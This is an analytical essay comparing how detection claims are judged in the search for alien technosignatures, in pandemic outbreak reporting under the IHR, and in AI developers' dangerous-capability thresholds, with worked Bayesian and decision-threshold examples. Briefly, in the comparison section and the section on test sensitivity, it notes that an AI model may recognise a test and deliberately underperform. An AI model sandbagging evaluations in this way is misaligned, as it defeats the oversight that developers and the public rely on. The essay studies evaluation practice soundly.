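# How detection claims become accepted when the stakes are high and the signals ambiguous: alien technology, pandemic pathogens and dangerous AI capabilities

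## What a detection claim is and how the three fields make one

A detection claim is a statement that someone has found a defined thing, based on evidence that others can assess. Most are routine, as when a laboratory reports bacteria in a water sample and nobody disputes it. For a few, wrongly accepting or rejecting the claim would have serious consequences, and the evidence could also have a much more ordinary cause. Astronomers searching for alien technology, health officials watching for pandemics and companies testing AI models for dangerous abilities all have to make claims of this kind.

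On 29 April 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia was observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, when it picked up a signal near 982 megahertz that was only a few hertz wide. No known natural object makes a signal that narrow. The signal seemed to vanish whenever the telescope turned to another part of the sky, and its frequency drifted slowly, as it would if the transmitter were on a moving planet. Smith, Price and colleagues (2021), in *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, ranked the signal among the most compelling candidates so far.

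In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating a cluster of patients with unexplained pneumonia. Pneumonia is common, and an odd cluster usually turns out to have been caused by a familiar infection. The cause this time was a new coronavirus, which went on to cause the COVID-19 pandemic.

In an imaginary AI case, a developer gives novices a harmless mock-up of the steps in making a biological weapon, lets half of them use its new model, and compares how often each half succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, described tests of this design in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Suppose the novices with the model do better by more than the margin the developer had set as its warning line. The model might help a real attacker, or the result might be misleading because the mock-up left out the hard parts or because the groups were small and one was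 lucky.

### Signals, candidates and mistakes

Each story starts with a signal, an observation that stands out and that the thing sought could explain. A signal that passes the first checks is a candidate. A candidate is confirmed when further evidence, preferably from people outside the original team, rules out other explanations well enough for the field to treat the thing as found. A false alarm is a claim to have found something that isn't there, and a miss is a failure to claim something that is there. The base rate is how probable the thing was before the new evidence.

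The Proxima Centauri search illustrates these terms. It was part of Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year programme that looks for signs of intelligent life at radio and optical wavelengths. Smith and colleagues reported that the software picked out 4,172,702 narrow signals in about 26 hours of observation. Only 5,160 of them appeared repeatedly when the telescope pointed at the star and never when it pointed away. The researchers inspected those and were left with one, which became known as BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1".

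Even then Smith and colleagues thought the odds were against it. Earlier searches had shown that such transmitters are rare at best, so any signal that survived the filtering was probably an unusual case of human interference. This base-rate argument was right about BLC1, which Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) traced to human radio interference in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*. They had found dozens of similar signals at other frequencies that the telescope had also recorded while pointing elsewhere. They would have preferred to call BLC1 a "signal-of-interest" and keep "candidate" for something stronger, but the name was already in common use.

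Strict filtering guards against false alarms but makes it easier to miss real signals. The observations in this search were so long that the team could not recognise a transmission lasting less than half an hour. Human interference on the same frequency could also have hidden a real transmission.

### Who looks and who decides

In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), teams of astronomers with telescope time look for technosignatures. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) defines these as observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used, such as narrowband radio signals, laser light, waste heat from energy use on a vast scale, or an artefact. The team that records a signal holds the data at first, but it can share them, as Breakthrough Listen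 did by putting its BLC1 recordings online, and anyone with a suitable instrument can observe the same star. The difficulty is telling extraterrestrial technology from Earth's; Sofia Sheikh told Scientific American that data are no longer the bottleneck.

The Declaration is a voluntary code of conduct. The Academy, a Paris-based body of space specialists, first adopted one in 1989, shortened it in 2010 and issued the current text on 1 June 2026. It covers how to check a candidate, what to tell the public and when, whom to inform, how to store the data, and whether to reply. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, described how they redrafted it, asking more than 350 people for comments and receiving 30 responses. They considered having organisations sign the document but chose instead to treat it as the shared responsibility of the whole community. No outside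 authority rules on a detection. The discoverers announce one when the investigators involved agree and the discoverers judge the certainty credible.

Outbreak detection is more formally structured. Clinicians, laboratories and national surveillance systems look for unusual disease, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, also follows up unofficial reports. The state where the outbreak occurs has the patients, samples and records, and makes the first assessment. WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal international alert.

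The International Health Regulations (IHR) set the rules for all this. They are legally binding on 196 countries, including all 194 WHO members, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. Each country must maintain the capacity to detect and assess health threats. Under the main articles as amended in 2024, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces, a state applies four questions to an event on its territory and, if the answers point to a possible PHEIC, notifies WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The amendments also created a higher grade of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. WHO counts 182 countries under the amended text and 14 under earlier versions.

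In AI, the developer's staff run most of the tests, sometimes with help from outside evaluators, which are independent bodies that test its models or review its evidence. The developer also holds the model, the training data and the internal records, and decides what the results mean. At the AI company Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" normally make the final determination, then share it with the board and with a trust that has an oversight role.

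An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards should follow. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers typical subjects, with thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems placed where they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. The company describes the policy as voluntary and has rewritten it several times. The original version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP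 v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter on its own. GovAI notes that such frameworks have nonetheless influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### The comparison with the search for aliens

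People have long thought about alien intelligence and artificial intelligence together. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, recounts how astronomers at the first US–Soviet SETI conference, in 1971, discussed whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it. Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik (2025), in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side*, a set of essays in the April 2025 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, turned the connection into a proposal about method, a "SETI for AGI". They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems able to perform any intellectual task a human can. They complained that companies trying to build it study its safety only as far as their leaders see fit, and that universities lack the money for a serious effort.

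Begoli and Sadovnik would begin by having computer scientists, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers agree on a definition of AGI. SETI researchers chose to look for certain narrow radio signals because they thought these were deliberate and that only intelligent life produced them. Nobody has an equivalent for AGI. People disagree about what "general" and "intelligence" mean, and about whether AGI includes consciousness.

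Begoli and Sadovnik turn next to measurement. When SETI researchers find a candidate, they say, an expert group checks it against established criteria, looks for repetition and brings in other observatories. AI has no such routine. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, is no longer enough now that chatbots converse so well. Begoli and Sadovnik suggest IQ tests as a baseline for one dimension, with further tests of creative problem-solving, rapid learning and goal-directed behaviour. But they caution that these tests assume a human subject, so a machine might score very high on an IQ test and still fail at much simpler tasks, or have abilities that no human test would reveal. Finally, they call for internationally recognised protocols, agreed in advance and modelled on SETI's emphasis on validation, openness and cooperation between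 countries.

The general idea is sound: decide what you are looking for, check it properly, and agree beforehand what happens next. The advice on definitions seems to me-

rit more doubt, because SETI's own practice points the other way. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) calls definitions of intelligence "slippery" and takes the word, in SETI's name, to mean only the ability to engineer technology that astronomers might detect. The field never solved the problem of defining intelligence. It found something observable to look for instead. Capability thresholds do much the same for AI: testers can ask whether a model would significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a weapon without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

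Begoli and Sadovnik concede that the comparison is limited. People will have made AGI themselves, probably gradually, so detecting it might take years or decades, whereas nobody controls whether aliens exist, and contact could be sudden. The comparison is also limited because SETI has found nothing yet, which they mention only in passing. SETI researchers have used their procedures to dismiss candidates but never to confirm one. Outbreak detection is a useful third case because health officials regularly face threats that turn out to be real.

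### What is different about an AI lab

An AI developer builds the model it tests and has usually trained it to be more capable than the last one, so a model can be expected to cross some capability threshold eventually, whereas an astronomer starts out nearly certain that a candidate signal is interference. This difference in base rates makes the developer's claim easier to believe on evidence of equal strength. The developer can also respond to a finding by repeating the test, adding safeguards or withholding the model.

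The lab also owns the evidence. Anyone can download the 19.5 terabytes of Proxima Centauri data. A government can withhold samples from an outbreak, but once the pathogen crosses a border, other countries have their own samples. Outsiders have no comparable way to get evidence that an AI developer withholds. Anthropic publishes redacted reports on the risks from its models. It may redact material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, and undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists. Its policy requires a full outside review when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The oversight trust can request a review at other times.

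An AI company has financial reasons both to understate and to overstate how dangerous its model is, so an outsider cannot assume it is doing either. If the model crosses a capability threshold, the company may have to add expensive safeguards or delay the release, and Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". But calling a model dangerously capable also implies that it is powerful, which may please investors and customers. Governments have a clearer motive to keep quiet about an outbreak, because news of one can reduce trade and travel. Astronomers mostly have their reputations at stake.

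Unlike a distant transmitter, which behaves the same whether or not a telescope is pointed at it, an AI model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

A radio signal either came from alien technology or did not, however long it takes to find out, but an AI capability grows by degrees, and people choose where to set the threshold. Two competent teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it, particularly as Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would settle the question.

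The fields also differ in how much harm a delay can do. The BLC1 team observed Proxima Centauri again in November 2020 and April 2021, and published its answer about two and a half years after the original recording, a delay that harmed nobody. A pathogen spreads whether or not anyone announces it, so health officials have to act on much less evidence. Waiting may also be risky with an unreleased AI model, because staff may already be using it inside the company, including to help build its successor.

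| | Alien technology | Pandemic pathogens | Dangerous AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people seek | Technosignatures | Events that may become an international emergency | Abilities at or above a capability threshold |
| Who looks | Research teams with telescopes | Clinicians, laboratories, states, WHO | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who holds the evidence | The discoverers at first; others can often observe again | The affected state; other states once the disease spreads | The developer |
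| Who decides | The discoverers, with the investigators involved | The state notifies; WHO's Director-General declares a PHEIC | The developer's leadership |
| Main rules | Declaration of Principles (voluntary) | IHR (legally binding) | Safety frameworks (company policy, with some influence on law) |
| Base rate | Unknown; no confirmed case | Low for any one cluster, though pandemics recur | Rises as models improve |
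| Main interests at stake | Reputation | Trade, travel, politics | Revenue, investment, cost of safeguards |
| Response to being tested | None expected | None | The model may recognise the test |
| Form of the answer | Yes or no | Yes or no on the pathogen; a judgement on the threat | A position on a scale |
| Cost of waiting | Usually small | Grows as infection spreads | Depends on who is already using the model |

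## Deciding in advance what would count

A team that decides what counts as remarkable only after collecting a lot of data will usually find something remarkable. Astronomers can look for odd frequencies, timing or brightness, and over enough nights one of these will turn up by chance. So it matters a good deal whether those claiming a detection wrote down their criteria before they saw the evidence.

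Suppose a test gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time when the thing is there and 1 per cent of the time when it isn't. A positive result is then 90 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. Now suppose the team runs 50 such tests, all independent, and reports one that came out positive. The chance of at least one positive is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, if nothing is there, and close to 100 per cent if something is. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 90 to about 2.5. The published result can look the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how many tests the team ran to tell which ratio applies.

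Criteria set in advance also restrain people who would rather not find anything. A health ministry worried about tourism, or a company facing the cost of new safeguards, can nearly always think of a reason why the latest result doesn't count as "serious" or "dangerous", but this is harder if it published its definition before the result came in.

The drawback is that people can only write down what they have already thought of.

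### Radio signals

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested listening near 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen emits radio waves, because astronomers anywhere in the galaxy would know it. Modern receivers can monitor many frequencies at once, so searchers no longer have to guess one. Their criteria now mostly concern the signal's form.

SETI researchers look for very narrow radio signals because the atoms and molecules in a natural gas cloud move at different speeds, which spreads their emission over a range of frequencies. Even masers, natural clouds that amplify microwaves much as a laser amplifies light, produce lines hundreds of hertz wide, whereas a transmitter can put all its power into a band one hertz wide. Narrow signals can also be detected at much lower power, because a receiver picks up noise in proportion to the width of the band it covers.

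The drift in frequency comes from acceleration. If a transmitter at frequency *f* accelerates along the line of sight at rate *a* relative to the telescope, the received frequency changes at a rate of *fa/c*, where *c* is the speed of light. A point on the Earth's equator accelerates at about 0.034 metres per second squared as the planet turns, so a distant observer would see a 982-megahertz signal from there drift by up to about 0.11 hertz per second. A transmitter on the ground near the telescope doesn't accelerate relative to it, so searchers discard signals that show no drift. This removes only some of the interference, because satellites accelerate and the frequency of cheap electronics changes as they warm up.

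Astronomers can also filter signals by their position on the sky. They can identify a strong local transmitter by turning the telescope away from the star, because the transmitter's signal will still leak in from the side.

The Proxima Centauri team had built these rules into its search before anyone knew about BLC1, so readers could judge from its figures how surprising it was that a single odd signal passed them.

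The same rules also exclude many artificial signals. Mobile phones and Wi-Fi spread their signals over millions of hertz, so alien astronomers using the narrowband criterion would miss much of what humans transmit. A beam that sweeps past Earth only once would fail the repetition test, and a probe crossing the solar system would fail the requirement of a fixed position among the stars. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that the telescope received no signal of the chosen kind, above a certain strength, during the observation.

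Arguments are much harder to settle when nobody has set criteria in advance. In 2017 astronomers found 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system that accelerated slightly without a visible comet tail. The Harvard astronomers Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb proposed that it might be a thin artificial sail. Most of their colleagues preferred natural explanations, but nobody had stated beforehand how much unexplained acceleration would count as a sign of technology.

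### Outbreaks

Health officials learned the danger of a short list from SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus. Until 2007, the International Health Regulations (IHR) required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty under the IHR to report SARS, which spread from there to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003. The present Regulations, which WHO's members adopted in 2005, keep a list in Annex 2 and add a set of questions there for events that are not on it.

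Four diseases require notification whatever the circumstances, even for a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For another group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, officials must always work through the questions. They must do the same for any other event that might matter internationally, including one whose cause they don't know. The questions are:

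1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If any two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO.

In an invented example, a hospital in a border town admits nine adults with severe pneumonia over ten days, and three die. Two of the nine are nurses at the hospital, and tests for influenza and the usual bacteria come back negative. The impact is serious, since Annex 2 lists infections among health staff as one of its examples, and the event is unusual, because nobody can identify the cause. Those two yeses are enough to trigger the duty to notify. One patient is a lorry driver who crosses the border every week, so the answer on spread may also be yes, but the official doesn't need a third yes. The official also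 doesn't have to know what the pathogen is or think a pandemic is likely.

Now suppose the laboratory finds *Legionella*, a bacterium that people catch from contaminated water droplets and hardly ever from each other, and traces it to the hospital's pipes. Three deaths are still serious. *Legionella* outbreaks happen every year, so most officials would not call this one unusual, though one might argue that the illness was more severe than expected, which Annex 2 also gives as an example of an unusual event. The risk of spread abroad is small, and travel restrictions are unlikely unless the town is a resort full of foreign visitors. Two conscientious officials could read the same file and count different totals, one yes or two. They could not have disagreed in this way about a new influenza subtype, because the first confirmed case would have been enough.

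### The AI thresholds in force

AI capability thresholds resemble Annex 2's questions more than they resemble a telescope's filters. They are sentences, and somebody has to interpret them.

The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and during development as well for models at its "Critical" level. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying those thresholds in September.

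| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | High: meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
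| Novel biological and chemical weapons | The model can replace a scarce world-leading specialist in a well-funded team's project | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat alone | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | None | High: automation removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: the model can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
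| AI research | The model can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | High: equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant. Critical: fully automated research | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates; at a higher level, full automation of any research team's work |

OpenAI mostly defines its levels by what a model can do or help someone do. Google defines its misuse levels by expected harm, which no test can measure directly, because it also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them would fail for other reasons. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". To get early warning, it sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the real ones. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the real threshold. If Google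 judges that the model is still far off and the risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model with the same skills at Anthropic would have crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic has none. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out cyberattacks, though GovAI suggests that the company may consider them unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

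OpenAI's explanation also shows how easily a criterion can loosen when it is applied. It described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's wording is "without human intervention", and it specifies flaws "of all severity levels" in critical systems. OpenAI may only have been translating its jargon into plain English, but a model that needed a person to step in twice during an attack would fit the announcement's description and arguably not the framework's.

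### What counts as helping a non-expert

Testers call the extra ability that a person gains from a model "uplift". A model crosses the threshold for helping non-experts to make known biological weapons if it gives a large enough uplift to someone without specialist training. Applying this threshold requires deciding what counts as uplift, how much is enough, and who counts as lacking specialist training.

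The first decision is what to compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons but gives none for known weapons. Suppose 4 per cent of novices could complete a task with 2021 tools, 16 per cent with the AI models already on the market, and 20 per cent with a new model. The success rate with the new model would be five times the rate with 2021 tools, but a quarter higher than the rate with existing models.

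I think a fixed date is the better choice if the threshold is to track danger at all. If every developer compared its model only with the best one already on sale, each improvement could be small enough that no model ever crossed the threshold, even as the improvements added up without limit. But the conditions of 2021 are getting difficult to recreate. Volunteers have used chatbots for years, and search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so testers have to keep AI away from the comparison group and hope that habits from using chatbots don't affect the outcome.

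"Novice" is also hard to define. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which would include both a microbiologist with a year's experience growing cultures and a software engineer with no lab experience. Google's category is based more on resources than skill. Testers then have to choose whether to measure the average participant or the best few. The average makes sense if many people might try, but a few talented amateurs could do the damage, and a trial with a few dozen volunteers may not include one.

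Testers will not ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use written questions, computer exercises or laboratory work with harmless substitutes. OpenAI's threshold covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it, so a trial of production alone could satisfy OpenAI's wording without settling whether Anthropic's was met. OpenAI also defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic puts no number on "catastrophic" and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

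In a hypothetical trial, 40 science graduates use the model and 40 do not. Ten of those with the model finish every step of a harmless production exercise, against four of those without it. One careful reader sees success rates of 25 and 10 per cent and concludes that the model provides significant help, because it more than doubles the number of people who could do this. Another works out the margin of error, finds that the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 31 percentage points, and concludes that the trial has not established that the model helps at all.

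A larger trial would settle that disagreement, but the two readers could still disagree on other points without either misreading the threshold. If 4,000 graduates took part and the percentages stayed the same, the second reader could still point out that three-quarters of the assisted group failed, and that the exercise left out acquiring the pathogen and spreading it. The first could answer that an attacker would have more time than a volunteer and more than one attempt.

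### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic had run into this problem by February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Besides the promise to pause, the first version, from 2023, had fixed some of the testing method, such as a required safety margin between a model's tested level and the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped tests specified in advance because it thought they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It instead required an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

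Version 3.0 kept capability thresholds but changed their purpose. They now mark the points at which Anthropic thinks the whole industry should be able to make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic's own main obligation is to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must set out the evidence about the models, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify the risk that remains. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is now one finding among several, and crossing one no longer implies a pause.

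Anthropic (2026) based its case for the change on experience, writing in its announcement of the new version that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also admitted in its log of policy updates that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automated research now required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

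A company can write "probably not, but we can't exclude it" in a report, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't allow. GovAI also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Removing that penalty should make it easier to be candid. Other companies are also moving towards written arguments. When a model reaches a critical level, Google supplements its assessment with a "safety case", a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, calls such documents an "aspirational north star".

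The argument against this approach is that a company can publish a risk report and release the model anyway. Under the old policy, releasing a model above a threshold without the promised safeguards would have been a visible breach, which would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps prompted regulators to respond. GovAI doubts that there would be the same reaction if Anthropic published a risk report that described the danger as unacceptable but defended the release. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. It has kept changing the remaining thresholds, too. It revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0, rewording its threshold for novel weapons in May and the one for automated research twice. It publishes each change with a reason, so outsiders can follow the changes, but publishing them doesn't prevent Anthropic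 from making more.

Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people believed. An escape clause allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones, and GovAI's analysts had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They disliked the change at first but came to accept it because they preferred openness about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

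I find the argument from ambiguity only partly convincing, because the terms "serious" and "unusual" in Annex 2 are no more precise than "significantly help", yet answering yes to two such questions obliges a state to notify WHO. Notification is unwelcome but manageable, and someone else then decides whether there is an emergency. Anthropic had attached its vaguest thresholds to safeguards that it thought it might be unable to build alone, so any doubt about a test result could be worth a great deal of money. Doubt did much less harm where Anthropic could afford the safeguards. In May 2025 it put its stronger biological protections in place without establishing that a model had crossed the threshold.

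## How much evidence is enough to believe a claim and to act on it

Anthropic added those protections because it thought the possibility that its model could help someone make a biological weapon was too serious to ignore, though it did not claim that the model could. People reason the same way when they insure a house they don't expect to burn down. Anyone with ambiguous evidence therefore has to work out how probable the claim is and, separately, how probable it would have to be to justify a precaution.

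### How probable is the claim?

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows how far new evidence should move a probability. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, meaning one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

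The odds before the evidence come from the base rate. The numbers in the three examples that follow are illustrative.

Suppose one in 100 unexplained clusters of pneumonia comes from a new pathogen that could spread widely. A screening test flags 95 per cent of the dangerous clusters (its sensitivity) and clears 98 per cent of the harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 clusters, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 harmless clusters, or 198. So only 95 of the 293 flagged clusters, about 32 per cent, are dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answer by multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 47.5 (0.95 divided by 0.02), which gives odds of 47.5 to 99.

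Although the test is rarely wrong, two-thirds of its alarms are false because harmless clusters far outnumber dangerous ones. A positive result from a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the probability that an alarm is real to about 96 per cent. Repeating the first test on the same sample would raise it much less, since a contaminated sample can give a false positive twice.

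Suppose that one in a million initially promising candidate technosignatures comes from an alien transmitter. To be 90 per cent sure of one, an astronomer has to move from odds of 1 to 999,999 to odds of 9 to 1, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about nine million. Even if a real transmitter were certain to produce that evidence, interference would have to produce it no more than about once in nine million cases. This standard is hard to meet in a large search. The software in the Proxima Centauri search picked out more than four million narrow signals, so a one-in-a-million coincidence should have turned up about four times.

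The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a shorter version of this in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." In terms of Bayes' rule, a claim with a very low base rate needs evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Ordinary checks can provide that evidence. If seven independent checks all succeeded, and each was ten times as likely to succeed with a real transmitter as with interference, their combined ratio would be ten million. The hard part is making the checks independent, because two telescopes can pick up interference from the same satellite.

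The maxim doesn't specify a base rate, and people who agree about the evidence can disagree about the base rate. Someone who thinks one promising signal in a thousand is alien needs a likelihood ratio of only about 9,000 to be 90% confident that a particular signal is. People also apply the maxim to claims that are important but not necessarily improbable. It would matter a great deal if an AI model could help a novice make a weapon, but this may not be improbable, because developers keep making their models more capable.

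Suppose a developer estimates from the trend that there is a 30 per cent chance its new model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer's tests flag 80 per cent of models that have crossed and clear 80 per cent of those that have not. The odds that the model has crossed start at 3 to 7. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 12 to 7, a probability of about 63 per cent. A negative result has a ratio of one quarter, which lowers them to 3 to 28, or about 10 per cent.

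So a positive result from this rather poor test makes its claim about twice as probable as a positive result from the excellent pathogen test did. A negative result is much less reassuring. It leaves a 1 in 10 chance that the developer's AI model is dangerous, whereas a negative pathogen test leaves a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the cluster is dangerous.

The sensitivity of the AI tests may be lower than 80 per cent. To measure it properly, testers would need a collection of models that they already knew to be dangerous. Sensitivity also probably varies with the level of danger the tests look for, as it does in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing. If the developer's tests caught only half of the models that had crossed the threshold, perhaps because some models deliberately underperformed, a negative result would still leave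 a 21 per cent probability that the model had crossed it.

### How probable does it have to be?

Early in the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) described the choice that officials have to make while the threat still looks modest. An intervention such as closing schools or vaccinating on a large scale does comparatively small but nearly certain harm, while doing nothing carries an unknown chance of much greater harm.

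A little algebra turns this into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and *L* the loss that a needed precaution avoids, after subtracting what the precaution itself costs. On average, acting gains *pL* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when *p* is above

*p\* = C / (C + L)*

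Let *C* be the harm done by a needless precaution and *L* the net harm prevented by a needed one. A precaution is justified when the odds of danger are better than *C* to *L*. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is a 50 per cent probability of danger. If *L* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

In the AI example, a negative result leaves a probability of 10 per cent, twice the threshold for acting under the 1-to-20 ratio. The developer should therefore add the safeguards anyway, and the test could not have changed the decision. A negative result would change it only if that result were nearly nine times as likely from a model below the capability threshold as from one above it. At the same specificity, the tests would have to catch more than 90 per cent of dangerous models. A developer can do this calculation before paying for the tests.

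The same result may still matter for a different decision. Shelving the model would cost far more than adding safeguards. If the ratio for shelving it were 1 to 1, the developer should shelve it after a positive result, when the probability is 63 per cent, but not after a negative one. Whether evidence is enough therefore depends on the decision. An astronomer may reasonably book a second telescope to check a signal that has one chance in a thousand of being alien, but would be foolish to hold a press conference about it.

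The formula depends on *L*, which is usually a guess, and a large enough guess can justify any precaution. If the imagined loss is a million times the cost of the precaution, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify acting. Anyone who argues this way should have to defend the probability as carefully as the size of the disaster, and should say whether the precaution will work. A safeguard that stops only half of attacks avoids roughly half the loss, which raises the threshold for acting from 5 per cent to about 9. The formula also treats the decision as a single choice, but people can wait for more evidence, take part of a precaution, or take one that they can reverse.

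A more serious problem for AI is that the developer bears *C* while the public would suffer most of *L*. Suppose the true ratio is 1 to 20 but the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss. For the developer, the ratio is then 1 to 2, so it would not act until the probability passed 33 per cent. It could report its test results honestly and still add safeguards far too late.

### Should scientists weigh the consequences?

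In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must weigh the consequences of mistakes themselves, and so make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake "inductive risk". Rudner's example was that a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs better evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

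Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and let others decide what to do. In the terms used above, the scientist supplies *p*, and a minister or chief executive supplies *C* and *L*. One advantage is that elected officials, unlike virologists, answer to the public for their decisions. Another is that a hospital and an airline can use the same probability while setting different thresholds.

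Rudner had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that saying the probability is 10 per cent also means accepting a hypothesis, which could be wrong. Heather Douglas took the argument further in 2000 by showing how much judgement goes into the data before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples was research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on different occasions and disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as cancer is less likely to miss a real case but more likely to raise a false alarm.

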